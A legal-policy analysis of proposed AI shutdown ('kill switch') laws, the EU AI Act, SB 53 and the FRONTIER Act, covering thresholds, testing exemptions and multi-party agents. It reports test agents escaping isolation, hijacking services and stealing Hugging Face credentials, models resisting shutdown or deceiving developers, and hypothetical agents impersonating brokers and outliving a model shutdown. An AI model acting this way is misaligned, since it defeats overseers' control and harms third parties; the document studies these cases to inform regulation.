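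The Wexcombe Trust, a charity, lets 40 million people use Dunlin for free. The Trust does not meet the bill's revenue condition for coverage, and the bill also exempts any entity that provides a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". Dunlin could cause as much damage as a paid model of the same ability, so the exemption must be meant to protect research and charity. The revenue condition already does this for anyone who earns little or nothing.

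The exemption therefore matters mainly to services that earn a lot, and its wording could unintentionally exempt some of them. It depends on how people use the system, regardless of whether they pay. A company that sells subscriptions to individuals and forbids business use in its terms could argue that its system is for personal use only, even if it earns $3 billion a year. Limiting the exemption to providers that neither charge users nor sell advertising would remove this argument.

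### The meaning of "such technology"

The Kill Switch Act covers a company that operates "a covered technology", makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million from "such technology". That phrase could mean a single model or all of the company's models above the $100 million line combined. The single-model reading fits the grammar better, because "such" refers back to "a covered technology", but the combined reading fits the bill's purpose better.

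The choice can decide whether the Act covers a large company. Suppose Larkfield sells four models, each above the computing threshold and each earning $400 million a year. If the phrase means one model, Larkfield has no duties under the Act, because none of its models reaches $500 million. If it means all of them together, Larkfield's total of $1.6 billion is well over that threshold.

A company could also restart its earnings count by replacing its model. Suppose Larkfield retires Heron on 31 December 2027 and launches Heron 2 the next day. On the one-model reading, Larkfield no longer operates the system that earned the money, and the system it does operate has no earnings from the previous year. The bill doesn't define when a new version counts as a new technology, which matters a lot when developers release new models several times a year.

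The problem is smaller if Larkfield keeps selling Heron alongside Heron 2. Heron's revenue makes Larkfield a covered company, and it must then be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could well include Heron 2. The one-model reading therefore causes the most problems when a company is new, spreads its revenue over several models, or replaces its models completely.

Even if revenue from all models above the computing line counts, a developer can fall outside the law when its customers move to a model below the line. Suppose Larkfield distils Heron into a cheap version, Heron Mini, which falls below the line. Most customers move to Mini, which earns $1.7 billion, while Heron earns $300 million from a few banks and laboratories. Mini's revenue doesn't count on either reading, so Larkfield isn't covered, although Heron is still in use. The US House text of the FRONTIER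 Act avoids this problem by counting a developer's total gross revenue, as SB 53 does.

Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, calls the revenue threshold very high and says it should ease fears that the bill will reach ordinary businesses that use AI, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. That is a good reason to apply the revenue condition to firms that build on another company's model, but a weaker one for exempting developers below the threshold. Few companies that can train a model with $100 million worth of computing are small, and the exceptions are mostly charities and research groups with donated computing. A drafter could drop the condition for developers and keep it for everyone else, which would cover Brightwater from the day it released Kestrel and make the meaning of "such technology" much less important.

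### Testing for capability, counting users or counting spending

Finch is not covered because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A law could instead base coverage on tests of each model's abilities. For example, it could cover any model that breaks into more than a fixed number of practice networks. Finch and Heron would then be treated the same if they performed equally well.

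Arnold and Bernardo agree that capability tracks risk more closely than computing power does, but say it is harder to define and measure. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power the training will use, so it can plan for its duties. It learns the model's capability score only after training, and the score depends on how hard the testers tried. Arnold and Bernardo propose using computing power as a first filter and capability tests as a complement.

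However, if a law tests only the models that pass the computing filter, it will never test Finch. A better rule would also presume that a model distilled from a covered model is itself covered, until tests show that it lacks the dangerous abilities. Pellworth knows what it trained Finch on, so it could tell whether the rule applied. Arnold and Bernardo also propose exempting a model once it has fallen out of use or has gone months without materially contributing to the risk in question. This would keep the presumption from covering harmless models forever.

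Counting users is much easier than measuring a model's ability. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a statute that the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) drafted as a model for Congress, sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. A developer above that threshold would have to publish a description of how its model should behave if minors might foreseeably use its products. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

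Both texts use the number of users for harms that grow with the size of the audience, and neither relies on it for catastrophic risk. HB 286 used thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue to decide who needed a public safety plan. This division is sensible because a model with only 300 customers can still break into a power company's network. Ball's definition would also count one person who runs 10,000 agents as one user.

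Ball's draft applies its duties on catastrophic risk to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on research over 36 months, whatever their revenue. Spending has a clear advantage over revenue as a test, because a developer spends the money before it releases the model. Suppose a laboratory has spent $3 billion and sold nothing. Ball's draft would require it to publish a safety framework saying whether and how it can promptly shut down the copies it hosts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same laboratory would stay in the lowest tier until it had earned more than $50 million, and would need neither a framework nor an audit. The drawback of a spending test is that it measures the company and not the model, so Pellworth, which might spend only $50 million in total, would again not be covered.

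The remaining option is to let an agency name the systems it considers dangerous, as the European Commission can. The agency could cover Finch as soon as it had evidence of what Finch could do. But the agency has to know the model exists, and a company can't tell in advance whether it will be on the list. Designation therefore works best as an addition to a numerical test, for the few cases the test misses.

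### Letting an agency redraw the line

The Kill Switch Act comes close to designation because the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall update by rule" its definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security, the technology's capabilities and how its developer makes it available, and anything else the Secretary finds relevant.

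The department could use this power to fix most of the problems in this section. It could replace the $100 million figure with a number of operations, count revenue from the current year, define "such technology" and cover distilled models. The first update has the same 90-day deadline as the rule that creates the shutdown duty, so the department could make these changes before any company has to comply. It could not change the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use, which the US House of Representatives text places outside the updating power, so only Congress could remove the exemption if it turned out to protect a large subscription business.

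The best argument for such a power is that numerical tests go out of date quickly. Fortune (2024) reported in July that no model had reached the threshold in SB 1047, which California was then debating and which was also $100 million in computing. Two years later, the Kill Switch Act uses the same figure to identify systems that its sponsors already consider dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete, either because large models turn out to be harmless or because small ones become dangerous. They criticise SB 1047's final text for allowing updates only for inflation.

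They also list three objections to updating: frequent changes make it hard for companies to plan, an agency may extend the law far beyond what legislators intended, and it may lack the expertise to choose well. All three apply to the Kill Switch Act. A company near the threshold could gain and lose its duties from one year to the next. The Secretary could lower the computing threshold until the Act covered the modest models inside search engines and medical software, and could cite any factor as relevant. A company would surely argue in court that the power to "update" a definition does not include replacing it, but the bill sets no limit that would settle the dispute.

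An administration that disliked the law could also use this power to raise the revenue condition to $50 billion, which would leave almost no companies covered. This concern is realistic because in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, whose heaviest duties applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year.

The FRONTIER Act would limit the agency much more tightly. An under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but never lower them. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This would give companies certainty and answer Sacks's complaint, since officials could raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

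But the bill tells the under secretary to consider advances in training efficiency and does not allow the under secretary to lower the threshold. This is contradictory, because such advances let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. SB 53 is more cautious. California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This prevents overreach, but a model like Kestrel could be on sale for months before legislators voted.

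The power to widen or narrow the law's coverage is worth having if the statute limits it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that would let an agency add only models that are among the most advanced in some field or that materially increase a named risk. Under such a clause, the department could add Finch after tests showed that it could break into networks, but could not add a program that checks prescriptions. Congress could also set a minimum scope that no rule may reduce, such as every hosted model above 10²⁷ operations, so that a hostile administration could not exempt every model.

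Changes to the general test could follow a yearly schedule, with several months' notice. A single dangerous model needs a faster procedure. The department could designate the model based on published evidence, give the developer 30 days to build the shutdown capability, and let the designation lapse after a year unless new tests supported it.

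## Covering models in testing and internal use

Suppose Larkfield trains a successor called Heron 2 and for eight months lets only its own engineers use it. They run hundreds of agents on it to write code, look for faults in Larkfield's servers and plan the training of Heron 3. A law that applies only once a model is sold or released, or a user opens an account, doesn't cover Heron 2 during those months, even though it may be Larkfield's most capable model.

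Companies often use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that AI researchers generally expect a company's best models to be internal ones. Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, is most concerned about companies using a model to design and train its successors, because people may be less able to understand or control the result.

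Testing is harder to regulate than internal use because there are good reasons not to regulate it. Testers have to remove some of the safeguards that customers get to find out how dangerous a model is. OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because testers learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses. Other researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, for example by giving one a hidden objective to test whether auditors can find it.

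A law that treated models in testing and internal use as defective products would hamper research that lawmakers rely on. In a statement that Congressman Lieu's office published in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which models resisted shutdown. If every such result counted as a triggering incident, a company could record fewer incidents by testing less.

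### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards. The other was a research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never meant to release. The tests had no direct internet access, but agents running on both models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement that all the evidence suggested the agents were looking for the answers to the exercises.

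The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published later and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI training runs reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some of the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity by agents in an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
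| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service. It takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach. It has told the police but does not know which model was responsible. |
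| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd behaviour in an ExploitGym test. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the prototype and its derivative models. |
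| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the prototype's family. |

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public.

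Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI connected its agents with the breach 12 days after they reached the internet, and partly by chance. On 19 July, agents interfering with OpenAI's own network triggered an alert unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

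OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the earlier signals. It also shut the model down more slowly than one might expect, given how few people used it. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on the prototype's family had stopped, but they took six more days to find the last version. A shutdown drill can miss a copy like this.

### The testing exclusion in the Kill Switch Act

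The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the breach when they presented the bill, but the breach can't have shaped the bill's wording, because their draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

The bill's emergency orders and incident reports both depend on a "covered incident", which must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. ExploitGym was a structured test, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

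The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment" and a simulation of real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real and outside OpenAI's control. If a test ends when the model leaves the controlled environment, this one ended on 8 July, before the agents did anything to Hugging Face.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "other structured testing". The US House of Representatives text defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets three requirements, one of which is a controlled environment. "Other" structured testing presumably fails at least one of them, so it could include a test whose environment was never properly controlled. A regulator could answer that a court should read the general phrase in light of the specific one before it, so that both require containment, and that Congress would be unlikely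 to exempt an attack on an uninvolved company just because it happened during a test. But on the wording alone, Tom's Hardware is probably right.

Even if the test had ended, the regulator would still need an event on the bill's list. Nobody died, and neither company has described damage near the $100 million that the bill requires for unintended harm. The most likely candidate is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI could argue that its agents pursued the goal it gave them, which was to solve the exercises, and that only their methods were unintended. The regulator has a good reply, because the bill's examples include a model that alters safety restrictions without authorisation, and these agents got past the restrictions on their network. A drafter could settle the matter by adding unauthorised access to another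 person's systems to the bill's list.

The exclusion does not affect the duty to have a shutdown capability, which applies before anything goes wrong. OpenAI earns enough from selling other models to come under the bill, so it would arguably have to be able to shut down the prototype too.

### Research and testing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial, in which a provider tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was not a planned trial, so it does not seem to count as such testing, even though the target was a real company.

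The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" is also unhelpful to a regulator because it excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market (European Union, 2024). OpenAI's prototype closely fits that description.

The Commission has put forward two ways the Act could apply despite the exemption. In September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. But the following month, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

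Pistillo makes the best legal argument for treating internal use as placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU. An agent is a model built into a system, so a company that gives its staff in the EU agents built on its own model could bring that model under the Act. The argument would cover Heron 2 if Larkfield's engineers in Dublin used it every day.

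It works less well for the July tests. OpenAI could reply that it was still testing the system and had not put it into service, or that it was not using the system in the EU. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

The official's argument makes more practical sense but has less support in the Act's text. The Act's duties start when a provider supplies something, and nobody supplied the agents to Hugging Face. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act needs an update if the exemption is broad enough to cover escaped models.

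OpenAI would find it harder to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. To separate science from product development, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes them by the scale and purpose of the work. Under that law, scientific research takes place at laboratory scale and under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. A small model that researchers train to deceive and never connect to anything would pass both tests. OpenAI trained its prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents, which are useful qualities in a product, and the conditions turned out not to be controlled.

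The Commission's strongest case may concern the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, Article 2(8) no longer exempted work on it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI properly assessed the risk of running GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards. OpenAI would answer that the prototype did most of the damage.

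### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
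- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The July breach fits these poorly. It injured nobody, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so any disruption was reversible. It might have breached fundamental rights if the agents took Europeans' personal data, but on 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached any customer data. It is debatable whether stolen code and a week of repairs amount to serious harm to property. The definition is better suited to products that injure their users than to agents that break into a company without shutting it down.

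In practice the companies have reported more than the definition clearly demands. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had found that its own models broke into three organisations during tests. OpenAI also filed a report about agents that had taken over a German website in the spring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. These reports show that companies can tell a regulator about testing accidents without stopping their research, but not that the law requires them to. A company with more to hide could read the definition more narrowly.

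### The Commission's planned investigations

Reports alone did not give the Commission a full picture. On 6 November it asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

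On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it could wait until January. The Commission has officially said only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources acknowledge the research exemption but say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would not need to decide whether an escaped model is on the market, but the theory applies only to models that already come under the Act.

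The dates are another obstacle, because the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July and the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI would surely contest a fine for conduct that predates the power to impose one. It can't use that defence for its answers to the Commission's questions. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined simply for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers.

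### Internal use in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 expressly mentions internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its models. It must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments. These duties were in force in July, so California could ask what OpenAI's framework required when agents misbehaved in a test, and whether staff followed it on 27 June.

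SB 53 is limited by the word "catastrophic", which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A framework could cover risks of that size thoroughly and leave out a break-in at one company. Most incidents developers must report also involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is much narrower than the Kill Switch Act's because it depends on the test's purpose. ExploitGym tests attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI, so the test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting. But OpenAI could say that its agents got past the network controls without deceiving anyone. The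 breach was probably not reportable in California.

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would apply whether or not a model is sold, so it could cover Larkfield from the first weeks of training Heron 2. From then on, Larkfield would have to tell the government about serious incidents. But it would have to publish a report only when it released the model, so the public might learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company.

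The bill's emergency power would have been hard to use in July, because it requires the risk of catastrophe to be imminent. By the time OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, the attack had been over for a week. The Secretary of Commerce could argue that the danger lasted until 29 July, when the last version of the prototype stopped running, but would have to show that another attack could be catastrophic.

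The bill's most useful provision for a case like this may be the continuous outside assessment of the largest developers. Assessors could have questioned the decision to let the June test continue if their work included the network where OpenAI runs its tests. A yearly audit would probably have come too late to do that.

### Exempting a purpose, a place or an effect

To protect testing, a drafter can exempt activity based on its purpose, where it happens, or whether it affects anyone outside. The table applies each exemption to five cases. "Covered" means the event could lead to a report or an emergency order.

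| Case | Exempt if the purpose is testing | Exempt if inside a controlled environment | Exempt if no outsider is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 resists a stop command in a sealed test | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Heron 2 escapes a test and reaches the internet, but does nothing there | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Exempt | Covered from 8 July | Covered from 9 July, when they began using a stranger's account |
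| Heron 2, in daily use by Larkfield's staff, disables the company's monitoring | Covered, unless Larkfield calls the work research | Covered, unless the office network counts as controlled | Exempt |
| A test agent with permitted internet access deceives real people | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

A law that exempts activity by purpose burdens honest testing least, but it would have covered nothing in July. The exemption is also easy to abuse. Larkfield's engineers use Heron 2 to help build Heron 3, so the company could describe nearly everything they do with Heron 2 as research. SB 53's version is better because it exempts only the behaviour a test was designed to produce. But a hacking test is designed to produce hacking, so the exemption would also have to specify which targets the model may attack.

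An exemption based on where a model runs would have ended before the agents reached Hugging Face, and possibly much sooner. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. If the law had required the company to report it, someone outside could have asked how the agents got out and whether the tests should continue. Such an exemption would make it harder to run tests that need a live connection, such as a test of whether an agent can book a journey on real websites. A law could accommodate these by letting the tester list the permitted connections in advance and treating the list as the boundary. Control should also be judged by what happened rather than by the tester's description, since OpenAI called the environment its agents got out of "highly isolated".

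A rule based on effects protects the people an escaped agent can harm without restricting sealed tests. This is close to the Commission official's approach. But the rule applies only once an outsider is affected, so it would not have covered the June warning or the takeover of OpenAI's internal service in early July, the best opportunities to prevent the breach.

Covering models in testing would also burden testers other than the developers. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* that during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations, and one created fake online identities. A duty to report such events seems fair, because the people affected have the same interest in knowing about them regardless of who ran the test. An automatic order to stop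 the model everywhere would be excessive, since the fault may lie in one tester's setup.

The best exemption depends on both where a model operates and what it affects. A test would be exempt while the model uses only connections that the tester has approved in advance and acts only on systems whose owners have agreed. The exemption would end as soon as the model crossed either limit, whatever the test was for. To avoid too many trivial reports, the law could let testers log minor lapses, such as opening an unapproved web page, without reporting them. Testers would have to report a model that got past a barrier meant to contain it, or that used someone else's account or system without permission.

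Internal use should have no such exemption, because by then the company is relying on the model for its work. The duty to have a shutdown capability should start even earlier, when a developer first connects a model above the computing threshold to tools or a network, and it should continue during tests. This would add little to the cost of honest research. A small deceptive model trained by a university would fall below the threshold, and a company with enough money to train Heron 2 can also keep a list of where the model is running.

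## Covering agents built and run by several parties

Suppose the freight broker stops writing its own software and buys an agent called Drover from Tolland, a small fictional firm with $30 million in yearly revenue. Tolland advertises Drover for any office task that involves email, the web or payments. The software runs on the broker's computers in Rotterdam, but it sends each request for a next step to Heron through Tolland's account with Larkfield.

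On Monday the broker gives Drover access to its email, bank and booking accounts and asks it to find carriers for 300 loads by Friday. Drover uses the broker's card to rent servers from a hosting company, Quayside, and starts twelve more agents there, each with a copy of the instructions and a share of the loads. Eleven use Heron through Tolland, and the twelfth uses Finch, Pellworth's cheaper model, through an account that Drover opened.

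### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, developer of Heron | Requests and answers under Tolland's name | Heron, for Tolland or for everyone |
| Tolland, builder of Drover | The same traffic, sorted by customer | The broker's access to Heron; features of Drover, through a software update |
| The broker, operator of Drover | The task, its bank and email records, the bill for the servers | Drover on its own computers; passwords, bank access and the server rental |
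| Quayside, host | How hard its machines are working and which addresses they contact | Any machine it rents out |
| Pellworth, developer of Finch | Requests from the twelfth agent | Finch, for that account or for everyone |

Unless Tolland attaches a customer label to each request, Larkfield can't single out the broker and has to either recognise a suspicious pattern of use or suspend Tolland, which would cut off all of Tolland's customers. Larkfield also learns of a payment only if a later request mentions it.

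The broker can stop the most, but it may not know that the twelve agents exist until it gets Quayside's bill. Nikki Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI functions in their software. Even when they know, few seem ready to intervene. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks works in data security and has an interest in an alarming result, but a much lower figure would still be a problem.

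The law divides the duties differently. The next table applies if Larkfield earns $2 billion a year from Heron and the broker uses Drover only for freight.

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Tell builders what Heron can and can't do; assess and reduce systemic risks | Shutdown capability for Heron; incident reports |
| Tolland | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; design for human oversight only if Drover is high-risk | None, because it earns too little |
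| The broker | Assign a competent overseer, only if Drover is high-risk | None, because it doesn't offer the technology to others |
| Quayside | None for renting out machines | None |
| Pellworth | Document how it made Finch and what Finch can do | Probably none, because Finch took too little computing |

### A general-purpose agent under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so it treats Drover as an AI system. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on whether the system is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a builder should therefore ask what customers will use its agent for, and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, rather than whether its technology is dangerous. For an agent that can do any office task, those uses could include almost anything.

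In May 2026 the European Commission proposed an answer in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. This default is sensible because a builder could otherwise avoid the rules by keeping its product's purpose vague.

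But Tolland can easily avoid the default by adding a paragraph to its terms that rules out recruitment, credit assessment and the other listed uses. Some customers will ignore the paragraph, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the firm expects national regulators to follow them. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

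Suppose the broker ignores Tolland's terms and has Drover shortlist applicants for a driving job. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The broker would have to document a system it didn't build, and Article 25 lets Tolland withhold its own documentation if it clearly ruled out such a change. A firm with twenty staff could hardly comply, so in practice the rule works as a ban on this use, which can be enforced only if somebody discovers it.

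Article 25 is harder to apply when nobody chose the new purpose. When a carrier drops out on Wednesday, one of the twelve agents advertises for a temporary driver and ranks the replies. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act's fixed "intended purpose" does not suit a system that works out its own route to a goal, and that the split between provider and operator stops working when the operator adds tools and data that change what the system can do. The criticism is strong for this case. A regulator would probably pursue the broker, which started the agents, although Tolland was better placed to prevent the problem. The Commission could improve the final guidelines by recognising an exclusion only if the builder has tested that the agent stops, or asks for approval, when a task enters an excluded field.

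The draft treats several AI systems that feed into each other's decisions as a single system, so the broker could not evade it by claiming that the agent that ranked the drivers was separate from the one that hired them. But somebody would then have to document a system of thirteen agents, one of which runs on a model that neither Tolland nor the broker knew about.

The larger weakness is that the categories depend on the field of use, not on what the agent can do. Drover could empty the broker's bank account while booking freight and still not be classified as high-risk. Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents has a more useful classification. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from May and June, recommends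 assessing the field an agent works in, how far it can change other systems, whether its actions are reversible and how much it decides for itself.

The framework creates no legal duties, but a drafter could turn these factors into a coverage test. An agent might come under the law if it can spend more than a set amount without approval, start other agents, or change data on systems its operator doesn't own. This test would cover most useful agents, so its duties would have to be light, such as keeping a log and a working stop control. The Act's heavier duties would be reserved for the listed fields.

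### What continues after Heron stops

At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, Larkfield notices that some of the agents are posing as other brokers to get lower quotes. It stops Heron for Tolland's account, so Drover and eleven of its agents receive no further steps.

| Already under way | What happens after 2 p.m. | Who can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A job set for 6 p.m. to pay more deposits | It runs on time | The broker or Quayside, by ending it; the bank, by blocking the account |
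| €90,000 in deposits paid on Tuesday | The carriers keep the money | The bank, if a payment has not settled; otherwise the carriers, by agreement or court order |
| 140 emails accepting quotes | Carriers assign lorries and drivers | Nobody can reliably recall them; the broker can send corrections |
| The twelfth agent | It keeps working, using Finch | Pellworth, Quayside or the broker |

The 6 p.m. job is a short program that Drover wrote on Tuesday, and it runs without the model that was needed to write it. The twelfth agent continues because its instructions are ordinary text, which any sufficiently capable model can follow. If the other eleven saved their notes on a shared server, the twelfth could take over their loads too.

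Stopping Heron might even move Drover and the other eleven agents to another model. Builders can set an agent's software to switch models automatically when one stops responding, so that customers don't notice a fault. ITPro reports that Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to prepare for a shutdown by avoiding unnecessary dependence on one provider and looking for alternative models. That is good advice for a hospital that uses Heron to summarise notes, but the same arrangement would defeat a shutdown meant to stop an agent from doing harm. Drover's software can't distinguish a safety shutdown from a fault if both look like an outage. A law could require Larkfield to send a distinct signal when it stops an agent for safety reasons, and require builders to make their software halt when it receives that signal.

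A sudden stop can also cause damage. Suppose one agent cancels a lorry to book a cheaper one, and Heron stops between the two steps. The load then has no transport. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but Larkfield doesn't know what that is for a shipment of frozen fish. Tolland could design a general safe state, such as finishing or undoing any exchange of bookings before halting, and the broker could say which loads can't wait.

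### A wider duty to stop

To stop the agents' work as well as the model, someone would have to withdraw their credentials, end their processes and try to reverse their transactions.

The broker is best placed to withdraw the credentials, by changing its passwords, cancelling its card and calling the bank. Some logins remain valid after a password change until they expire, so it matters how the broker granted them. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions expire after a set time or session, be non-transferable, and never exceed those of the person it acts for. Had the broker's accounts enforced these limits, Drover could not have passed the bank login to twelve other agents, and access would have expired even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

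Ending the processes requires a list of them. Tolland could design Drover to record every program it starts, and to make each new agent check in with the broker's computer every few minutes and quit if there is no reply. The check-in would not stop the 6 p.m. job unless Drover had built the same check into it, so the broker needs a backup. It could rent servers that switch off after a day unless a person renews them, and Quayside could turn the servers off at the broker's request.

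Nobody can guarantee a reversal. The bank may have settled the payments, and a carrier that turned down other work because of an email may have a claim against the broker. The law can require a prompt attempt to reverse the actions and warn the people affected, but preventing irreversible steps matters more. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. It also accepts that watching everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. A broker that has to approve every message for 300 loads will soon approve them without reading them.

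Dayos, a Singapore automation company in the framework's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests partly by whether an error can be undone. An agent handles 60% of them, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The broker could do much the same. Drover could request quotes freely, and a person could approve acceptances in batches. Payments could wait an hour before leaving the account, which would make them easy to cancel with little disruption to the business.

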